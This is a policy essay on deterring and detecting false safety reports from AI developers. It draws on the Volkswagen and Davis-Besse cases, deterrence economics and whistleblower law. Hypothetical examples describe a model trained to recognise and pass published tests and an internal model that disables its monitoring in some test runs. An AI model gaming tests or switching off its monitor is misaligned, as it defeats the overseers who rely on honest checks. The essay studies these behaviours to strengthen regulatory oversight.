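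By 2012, parts were failing in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that every car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, because drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road, and employees told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

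The standard laboratory test couldn't detect the software, because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would look like. Similarly, if an AI regulator always ran the same published tests, a developer could train a model to pass them.

### What Volkswagen told regulators

The test results in Volkswagen's applications were probably genuine, because the cars did pass the tests. But an application also had to describe and justify every device that changed how the emissions controls worked under particular conditions. Employees explained the technology to officials in detail and left out the defeat device. They also falsely certified that the cars met American standards.

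The detailed application rules made the omission easy to prove. The Clean Air Act also makes it a crime to knowingly omit material information from a required document. California doesn't list what internal-use summaries must contain. If a developer reported genuine test results but hid that it had trained the model to recognise the test, the Attorney General would have to argue that the results were misleading. That argument looks strong, but someone would first have to tell the state about the training.

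Volkswagen claimed both publicly and privately that its cars met emission limits. A label on every engine said the car met federal and Californian limits, and advertisements called the cars "clean diesel". The Clean Air Act lets the EPA keep a carmaker's trade secrets confidential, but not its emission data. Volkswagen held technical meetings with officials in private, and later answered their questions in private too. Outsiders couldn't check those answers directly, but they could buy or rent a car and test whether the label was true.

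### The road tests and the false answers

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the laboratory. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

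The company took another 18 months to admit the cause, while the California board ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and in October 2014 employees blamed the discrepancy on driving patterns and technical problems. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, told the board that cars with a larger diesel engine didn't have the same problem. The board approved those cars the next day, although they also had a defeat device. Officials already had good evidence of a problem, but asking precise questions still didn't get them an honest answer.

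The threat of a penalty may even have prolonged the lying. In April 2014, employees showed a supervisor the substantial amount Volkswagen might owe for each car if regulators discovered the software, and the concealment continued. A company that has sold hundreds of thousands of illegal cars exposes itself to the full penalty at once if it tells the truth, while another lie might still work. A developer that had sent California several false summaries would face the same choice when the next one was due.

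The regulators had more success when they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for employees to use in hiding the software from the board at a meeting. The next day, an employee ignored the script and told officials that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18. In November, Volkswagen still publicly denied that the larger engines had illegal software, but 17 days later Audi admitted to the EPA that they did.

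### The $2.8 billion fine

As the admission approached, about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. In March 2017, the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, or about $4,800 per car. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also reports a civil settlement of $1.5 billion and charges against six executives and employees. Two Volkswagen employees, James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, went to prison in the United States.

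The fine could be that large because prosecutors relied on the alternative maximum of twice the gain or loss. They put the loss at $8.5 billion, after halving it to reflect the risk of litigation, and Volkswagen didn't contest the calculation. The fine range under the sentencing guidelines was then $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. Prosecutors took about 20 percent off the lower figure for cooperation and credited Volkswagen with $11 billion for compensating customers and paying into a pollution fund.

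A lie about an internal AI model would be much harder to punish on this scale. The model has no buyers to overcharge, so unless it had caused an accident, prosecutors might find no loss to double when calculating the fine.

### What FirstEnergy claimed about its inspections

FirstEnergy's false statements concerned the reactor head at Davis-Besse, a steel lid about ten feet wide and 6.5 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the lid to hold the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes the steel if the water leaks. Staff could inspect the nozzles only when the reactor shut down, normally for refuelling every two years. They pushed a camera through small openings around the lid, and radiation limited how long they could work.

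In 2001, the operator of a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks that could have made a nozzle shoot out of the lid. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote to operators to ask what they had inspected in the previous four years. It wanted vulnerable plants to inspect every nozzle by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its scheduled refuelling in spring 2002. It expected an outage starting in January to last 45 days instead of 34 and to cost more, mainly because it would have to buy replacement power.

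FirstEnergy sent the NRC five letters between September 4 and November 1 to justify waiting. The Sixth Circuit's opinion, which the NRC (2010) attached to a legal filing, compares the company's claims with what a government expert later saw on the inspection videos. The last column gives the number of nozzles visible enough for the kind of examination the NRC wanted.

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy claimed to have viewed, out of 69 | Nozzles visible on video | Nozzles visible enough for a proper examination |
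|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The court noted that FirstEnergy hadn't distinguished between viewing a nozzle and examining it properly. That ambiguity might explain part of the gap, but the number FirstEnergy claimed for the year 2000 was almost double the number of nozzles viewed at all.

In the drafts, Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the 2000 inspection, first wrote that staff had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles that year. Prasoon Goyal, another engineer, questioned the figure because so much boric acid had covered the lid. Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and when a contractor asked what that meant, he changed it to 90 percent. Goyal still had doubts and felt uncomfortable signing the form that approved the letter, but he signed it.

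David Geisen, an engineering manager, captioned photographs in a later letter as "representative", though the inspection videos showed much larger deposits. FirstEnergy also claimed that it had cleaned the lid well enough in 2000 to allow a good inspection in 2002. It later admitted in the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) that this was false, because staff had left substantial deposits on the lid.

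### Why the NRC let the plant keep running

The claim that staff had seen nearly all the nozzles in 1996 mattered most. FirstEnergy calculated that if the nozzles had been sound after that inspection, no crack could have started before May 1996. The worst crack would then need seven and a half years to become unsafe, so the plant could wait until spring 2002. If the claim was false, the calculation had no reliable starting point.

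NRC officials doubted FirstEnergy for months. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the agency had prepared an order to close the reactor by December 31 but then accepted a compromise in which the company would shut it down on February 16, 2002. The agency told FirstEnergy that the company's letters, together with what staff knew about cracking at other plants, provided "sufficient information to justify operation" until then.

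The letters may not have been the only reason for the delay. The trade magazine Engineering News-Record reported in *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* that the agency's Inspector General blamed the delay largely on officials' concern for FirstEnergy's finances. NRC chairman Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied that four of the Inspector General's five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Even if the Inspector General was right, the letters were material under § 1001, because they only had to be capable of influencing the decision.

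### The hole in the lid

The inspection that began in February found five cracked nozzles. In March, one of them moved, which led workers to a football-sized cavity. Boric acid had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, calls it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. An NRC official said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole.

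There is no good evidence that FirstEnergy knew about the hole either. According to the NRC, an analysis the company later commissioned for an insurance dispute concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy stood to benefit from that conclusion, and its own earlier investigation had suggested slower growth. But the criminal case didn't depend on when the hole formed, because the false statements were about how thoroughly staff had inspected and cleaned the lid and how much boric acid they had found on it.

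An AI developer could also exaggerate how thoroughly it had tested a model. It might tell a regulator that it had tested an internal model for sabotage in every setting where its engineers use it, when it had tested the model in only one. That claim would be false even if the developer sincerely believed the model was safe. It would also be easier to disprove than a claim that the model is safe, provided the developer kept its test records.

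### The rule on complete and accurate information

FirstEnergy was already subject to a stricter rule than the ones American AI developers face. The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (10 CFR 50.9) requires the information a plant operator gives the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule covers volunteered information as well as required reports. It doesn't require the agency to prove that the operator knew of an error, and the word "complete" covers material omissions.

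If California had such a rule, the fictional company that reported its hacking tests would break it just by leaving out its monitoring tests, though officials might still have to specify what a complete summary includes.

The nuclear rule also requires operators to report information with significant implications for public safety, even if no one asks for it. But an operator violates this requirement only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a company can avoid a violation by not drawing alarming conclusions from its own data. A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.5, forbids individuals from deliberately giving the agency false or incomplete information. The NRC opened an investigation under both rules in April 2002.

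### The settlement and the trials

The NRC (2006) fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine at the time. In January 2006, the company also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, with $23.65 million going to the Treasury and the rest to community projects. The agreement barred it from recovering the money through customers' electricity rates. FirstEnergy admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements, but it avoided a conviction.

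Prosecutors brought § 1001 charges against Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, the contractor who coordinated the company's response. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements. Geisen rejected a similar offer. In October 2007, a jury convicted him on three of five counts and acquitted Cook. A separate jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts, and an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2010.

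Geisen admitted that his captions were false but said he had believed them and relied on his engineers. The trial judge called it "a close case". The Sixth Circuit found enough evidence that Geisen knew the truth, including emails from Goyal about the deposits and an investigator's testimony that Geisen had watched the videos. It added that even if he didn't know, the jury could have found deliberate ignorance, partly because he wrote the captions without consulting anyone who had done the inspections.

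In 2009, an NRC licensing board considering whether to ban Geisen from the nuclear industry disagreed. It decided that the agency's staff hadn't proved he knew his statements were false, even though the staff had a lighter burden of proof than the prosecutors. Both tribunals saw his emails and heard his testimony but disagreed about what he knew, so prosecutors can't count on proving what an AI executive knew about a test.

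Geisen's punishment was much lighter than the five-year maximum. The Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) lists four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine.

### Who could have checked the claims

Researchers exposed the cheating in Volkswagen's cars without the company's help. Outsiders could not have done the same at Davis-Besse, because the reactor's lid was inside a sealed, radioactive building, and even the staff could inspect it only during a shutdown. Outsiders can test an AI model that a company sells without the company's help, but a model it keeps for internal use is more like the reactor.

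Publishing FirstEnergy's letters probably wouldn't have made much difference. Outsiders could probably already read much of what the company wrote, because NRC rules generally made a plant's correspondence about its licence public, apart from trade secrets and other protected material. FirstEnergy also made part of its case at two public meetings, according to the indictment. But a reader who doubted that plant staff had viewed 65 nozzles in 1996 had nothing to check the claim against.

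The inspection videos would have been far more useful than the letters, and FirstEnergy had them throughout the autumn. On November 8, Geisen showed NRC officials excerpts and controlled the playback. Allen Hiser, one of the officials, testified that Geisen skipped the segments of the 1996 video that showed large deposits. Geisen testified that he had played all of it. According to Hiser, Geisen also said that "the 2000 tape is even worse, so I won't bother to show it". When Hiser watched the videos during the investigation in 2002, he saw "a lot more boron than we had expected". If the NRC had insisted on the complete recordings, it could have learned much of this before it made its decision.

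Access would not have been enough unless officials acted on what they saw. Kwon and Casper point to the NRC's on-site inspectors as a check that AI regulation lacks, and Davis-Besse had such an inspector. During the 2000 shutdown, someone showed the inspector an image of rust and boric acid on the lid, which GAO (2004) reproduces. NRC managers later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in the agency's work during that shutdown, according to Inspector General Bell's *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004).

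FirstEnergy's false claims lasted only about six months, whereas Volkswagen sold its cars for years. This is partly because a reactor has to shut down to refuel. FirstEnergy could delay the inspection by weeks or months but not avoid it, and it had promised the NRC a full examination during the shutdown. An AI developer can keep using and retraining an internal model without ever reaching a date when someone has to inspect it.

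## Evidence on penalties, audits and publicity

Volkswagen and FirstEnergy lied to regulators even though they risked severe penalties. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard explanation for such choices in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh their gain against the expected penalty. On that assumption, a company will lie to a regulator when G > p × F, where G is its gain from lying, p is the probability of being caught and F is the penalty.

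### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion learns that one of its internal models sometimes switches off its monitoring. If the developer tells the regulator, it will have to stop using the model for a few weeks, so hiding the problem saves it the $100 million that the pause would cost. The table shows how likely detection must be before each penalty outweighs that saving.

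| Penalty | Amount | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one false summary | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| Maximum for a year of false summaries in California, New York and Illinois | $24 million | Cannot deter |
| European fine at 5 percent of the maximum | $60 million | Cannot deter |
| Federal criminal fine of twice the gain | $200 million | 50 percent |
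| European fine at 22 percent of the maximum | $264 million | 38 percent |
| European maximum, 3 percent of turnover | $1.2 billion | 8.3 percent |

California's penalty for a single false summary wouldn't deter this company even if discovery were certain, because the company would still gain $99 million. The European maximum fine would deter it once the chance of discovery passed one in twelve. But for misleading merger filings, the European Commission fined General Electric only about 5 percent of the maximum and Facebook about 22 percent. At General Electric's rate, the company would profit from lying even if the Commission always found out.

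The threshold for the federal fine is 50 percent however much the company gains, because the fine grows with the gain. All the thresholds fall if the authorities also take away the gain. The threshold would then be 7.7 percent for the European maximum and 33 percent for the federal fine.

In Becker's model, a rare but enormous fine deters as well as a frequent small one and saves money on inspectors. Legislators could therefore compensate for a low detection probability by raising the penalty, but only up to a point. If the chance of proving a lie about an internal model were 1 percent, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, a quarter of the company's turnover. A court would probably be unwilling to impose that fine for one false report that had injured nobody.

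### Prison, suspension and repeated lies

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, perhaps years after the executive who approved the false report has left with her bonus. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and Polinsky and Shavell's survey of law enforcement includes it among the extensions of Becker's theory. A prison sentence punishes the executive herself, but she is less likely to be caught than the company because prosecutors have to prove what she knew. The threat of prison also gives her a reason to avoid finding out whether a report is false.

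Losing permission to operate can cost a company far more than a fine, as it did for Cruise. If a regulator could stop the $40 billion developer from using its internal models until it corrected its reports, and each lost month cost $500 million, a two-month suspension would deter the lie at a 10 percent chance of detection. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use only to prevent an imminent catastrophe, so a false report alone would not be grounds for suspension.

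A developer that hides the same problem every quarter gives officials more chances to catch it. If each quarterly summary had an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the problem, the chance of discovery over two years would be about 34 percent. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because officials would be unable to check any of the eight summaries against the same inaccessible test logs.

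Past lies also make it more expensive to tell the truth, as they did for Volkswagen. Suppose a developer has sent California seven false summaries and the eighth is due. Confessing would certainly cost it up to $7 million, while lying again would cost it up to $8 million, but only if someone found out. Leaving all other costs aside, lying again has the lower expected penalty unless the probability of detection is above 87.5 percent.

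*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds confession to Becker's model. An offender who confesses pays about as much as he could expect to lose by keeping quiet. If the detection probability were 25 percent, the developer with eight summaries at stake would pay just under $2 million for confessing. The discount doesn't make the original lie more attractive, because the developer expected to lose $2 million anyway. The authorities save the cost of an investigation, and the offender exchanges an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

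The scheme works poorly when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty for confessing would have to be under $400,000, and a confession could bring lawsuits and bad press that cost the developer much more.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on false reports to a regulator comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to submit yearly emissions audits. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

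The penalties were already severe before the experiment. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and it could close a polluting factory or cut off its water and electricity. About one in ten of the factories had lost its utilities at least once in the previous year. Yet factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

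The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover an honest audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
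- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93 percent of factories as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. In 73 percent of the factories, the auditor had reported a level between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a much lower one. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

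The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one. Their honesty therefore depended on the system, and the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new one.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories, mostly because the dirtiest factories had cleaned up. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

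This result suggests that reports can be made more honest without public scrutiny. The experiment made false reports easier to catch and gave auditors less reason to write them, without publishing the reports or increasing the penalties for factories. The existing penalties then seem to have started working. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. But the reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect.

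An AI regulator would find Gujarat's system hard to copy. Engineers can remeasure a chimney ten days later by the same method, but a developer may have retrained its model in the meantime, and experts still disagree about how to test for deception. Random assignment also needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 participating audit firms each year, while few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them depend on the developers for access or income. The suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit is visible only when hundreds of factories report the same kind of measurement, and it wouldn't appear in free-form summaries from half a dozen developers.

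### Press releases about workplace safety

Publicity can itself also act as a penalty. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. It didn't announce the cutoffs, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below them.

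Johnson compared violations near workplaces fined slightly above the cutoff with violations near those fined slightly below it. The fines were almost the same, but those above the cutoff were much more likely to lead to a press release. His data covered 9,761 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres over the following three years. He estimates that one press release led to 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73 percent from the average of 2.3. The true reduction could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.9 violations. The effect shrank with distance but was still 0.66 fewer violations per inspection at 50 kilometres.

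According to *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), one OSHA press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that a former OSHA director recalled company lawyers telling him their clients worried more about the press release than about the fine.

In counties where unions were relatively strong, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres, but it made practically no difference where unions were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear that workers would use the information, for example to demand better conditions or higher pay.

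AI researchers rarely belong to unions, but they are scarce and can easily move to a rival company, which may give them similar leverage. Other developers would certainly hear about an official finding that one of them had lied. The news might deter them less than a press release deterred a small poultry plant, since the leading developers already get constant bad press.

OSHA's press releases announced violations that inspectors had already found. In Becker's formula, they increased F, the cost of a violation that came to light, but did not increase p, the probability of detection, at the inspected workplace. A state could use the same method without publishing any internal-use summaries, by announcing every proven false statement in general terms, but it would first have to discover the false statements.

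### When the securities regulator published its letters

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review listed companies' filings and send comment letters questioning anything that looks doubtful. In 2004, the SEC decided to make these reviews public, which provides evidence on the effects of publishing a regulator's correspondence.

In *The effect of enforcement transparency*, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) compared how financial markets responded to companies' quarterly earnings announcements after SEC comment-letter reviews, before and after the SEC made its letters public. The sample included all such reviews from 1998 to 2013, according to the law blog freewritings.law (2019). Market responses became significantly stronger after the change, which usually means that investors trust the figures more. Duro and colleagues concluded that the letters appear to be effective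 once investors can read them.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Market responses measure what investors believe, which may differ from how truthful a company is. In these years, American accounting rules were also changing after the Enron scandal, which makes a comparison of the periods before and after 2004 harder to interpret.

Publication may have affected the SEC as much as the companies. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021) describes research by Hutton, Shu and Zheng, and quotes Hutton's conclusion that transparency "effectively changes the behavior of regulators". But *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024) cites earlier findings that officials whose inspection results become public may become more lenient to avoid confrontations with the companies they supervise.

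AI summaries are much more secret than the SEC's reviews of company filings were before it began publishing its comment letters. The filings were already public, and anyone could request the letters under the Freedom of Information Act. Publishing the letters made it easy to see what officials had questioned. A state that receives internal-use summaries could similarly publish its questions to developers, with sensitive details removed, which would at least show whether officials were asking any.

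Investors would probably take less interest in the answers. They care about earnings because earnings determine what their shares are worth, and a sabotage test on an unreleased model may have little effect on next year's profits. Researchers and journalists would be more likely to read the answers, but they can't punish a company by selling its shares.

### Studies that vary the penalty

Johnson's study varied publicity and held the fines almost constant. A study that varied the penalty and held publicity constant would be more useful for confidential reports. None of the three field studies does this, though two others come somewhat closer.

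Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. When regulators fined one mill, violations fell by about two-thirds statewide the following year, whereas inspections that didn't lead to a fine had no detectable effect. Penalties therefore seem to matter, but other mills could respond only because they had heard about the fine, so the study doesn't separate the effect of penalties from that of publicity. Mills also measured their discharges regularly, which made violations fairly easy to detect.

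Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied officials who bought supplies for public hospitals in Buenos Aires. A well-paid official has more to lose if he is dismissed, so higher pay works rather like a heavier penalty. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, higher pay reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. If developers respond in the same way, tripling the fine for a false summary will achieve little while nobody checks the summaries. However, the price a hospital pays for syringes is much easier to check than a model's behaviour, so the study does not show how likely an AI audit would have to be for larger fines to work.

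### The case for confidentiality

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that publicity makes companies less candid. A developer that knows its report will appear in the newspapers may cut the frank passages or avoid running a test that could produce an embarrassing result. Some evidence suggests that people react this way.

In 1993, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement in the meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the language of the same transcripts and found that publicity made less experienced members conform more but also prepare better, and they judged the second effect to be larger.

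New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that providers responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. This is a closer parallel to a developer avoiding a test that its model might fail, since a developer under pressure to publish good results could similarly choose tests that its model was likely to pass.

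Aviation is the usual example of a confidential scheme that works. In 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped, but that airline had shared the warning only internally. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year and in 1976 handed the reports over to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots.

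NASA removes the names from the reports it receives and publishes many of them in a searchable database. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the FAA waives any fine or suspension. NASA has received well over a million reports. This shows that people will report mistakes under these conditions, but it doesn't show how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

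In 2001, a Danish law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential, protected controllers from punishment for the mistakes they reported, and made failing to report an offence. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes in *Just Culture* that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. The increase is too large to be chance, but the law made all three changes at once, so the increase can't be attributed to confidentiality alone.

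Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied companies rather than individuals. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, or if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model well, since a reduced penalty for confessing is worth more to a company that expects to be caught.

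Leniency can also reduce the gain from lying. In the example of the $40 billion developer, honesty cost $100 million because the company had to stop using its model. If officials let it continue under supervision at a cost of $20 million, the maximum European fine would deter a lie even if the chance of detection were only 1.7 percent. California's $1 million fine would still be too small. Officials could offer this leniency for the safety problem while keeping the full penalty for lying about it.

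The aviation model fits AI developers imperfectly. A report could cost an AI developer $100 million, far more than a pilot's report of a mistake would cost an airline. Removing names also protects developers less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few developers, so anyone who follows the industry could guess which developer had reported that its new coding agent disabled its monitor. California's planned yearly digest of incident reports will have the same problem.

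The risk of being caught also gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes, and developers often lack that reason. A controller may have noticed the mistake, and radar will probably have recorded it, so a pilot who says nothing takes a real risk of punishment. A developer whose internal model misbehaves may be the only party that knows. The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar governments from using a report against the developer that filed it, but a developer that expects nobody to find out can get much the same protection by not reporting.

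## How a false report about an internal model could be discovered

When a developer lies about an internal model, several people inside the company usually know, even if nobody outside does. At the fictional company whose model switched off its monitor in three of 200 test runs, the engineer who ran the tests and anyone who read the logs would know the result. The simplest way for a regulator to discover the lie is for one of these people to report it.

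### Employees who speak up

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, points out that the section doesn't protect someone who reports a serious danger that doesn't violate any law. Before SB 53, it was often unclear whether a misleading claim about a safety test was illegal.

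A ban on false statements closes much of that gap, because the lie itself becomes the violation. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* made this argument in July 2025, almost three months before SB 53 became law. It proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its own safety framework, because this "creates a clear legal violation that enables existing whistleblower protections to apply". SB 53's ban is broader, since it also covers misleading statements and statements about catastrophic risk.

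The ban makes it much easier for the engineer to report a false summary. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the summary is false or misleading, and she can point to a log that records three cases of interference and a summary that lists none. She doesn't have to judge whether the model could kill more than 50 people. The ban also gives officials a reason to act on her report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal.

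Employees' protection for reporting a false statement does not depend on the size of the penalty. SB 53 sets no penalty for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less, but a false statement by such a company about catastrophic risk is still illegal, so its employees are still protected if they report it. But if the FRONTIER Act displaced the state bans, a summary that was true but misleading would probably break no law, and an employee who reported it could lose her protection.

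SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the act, including a false statement. It protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. LawAI says this group could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

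Contractors are the main group left out of the act's whistleblower protections. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Developers also use contractors to run safety tests, so the person who saw the monitor fail might have no protection. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer could argue that the act covers some contractors.

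Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board each quarter on the reports and the company's responses. If a company retaliates, the state can fine it only $10,000 per violation, but the employee can sue for damages. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove it would have dismissed her anyway. The California Legislature also exempted covered employees' reports from public records requests. These rules protect reports made to the government or within the company, but not reports to journalists.

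Internal-use summaries are harder for employees to challenge because they are secret. An engineer can compare a published safety report with her own test results, but she may never see the confidential summary. Without reading it, she would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that it was false. The manager who wrote it may never have seen her test logs. A company could reduce the number of potential whistleblowers to two or three by limiting who reads the final text. States could prevent this by requiring developers to show each summary to the staff whose tests it describes, which wouldn't reveal anything to outsiders.

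Kwon and Casper add that insiders must recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care, and accept the risk to their careers even when the law protects them. The risk can also be financial. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

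### Whistleblowers outside California, and rewards

No federal law specifically protects AI company employees who report dangers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and protections for private-sector workers generally depend on the kind of wrongdoing they report. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of this gap. He introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

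In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in early November that the Senate hadn't begun debating the bill, after a vote to start debate failed in July.

Grassley's bill would protect someone who reported a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. A deliberate lie to a federal agency would qualify, because it breaks § 1001. A false summary sent only to California would break state law, so an employee who reported it would have to show that it also concealed such a danger.

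The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees and contractors, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The AI Office also runs an online tool for anonymous reports. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little to help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Reward |
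|---|---|---|---|
| California's Labor Code and SB 53 | Employees | Violations of law; covered employees can also report catastrophic risks | None |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to the public | None |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and some relatives | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | None |
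| Grassley's bill (pending) | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses and neglected dangers | None |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The same scheme would give people little incentive to report violations of SB 53, because 30 percent of California's maximum penalty for a false summary is $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. But 10 percent of a €600 million European fine would be €60 million, which might persuade almost anyone to report.

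Employees can sometimes earn a reward under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets them sue on the government's behalf when a company cheats the government out of money. The Act could apply if a developer lied about safety to get paid under a federal contract. Developers don't request payment in internal-use summaries, so the Act wouldn't normally cover a lie in one.

### Inspections and subpoenas

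Officials who suspect that a summary is false need the company's test logs and internal messages to prove it, but they must first know which system to ask about. New York's ownership filings identify the large developers but not the models they use internally.

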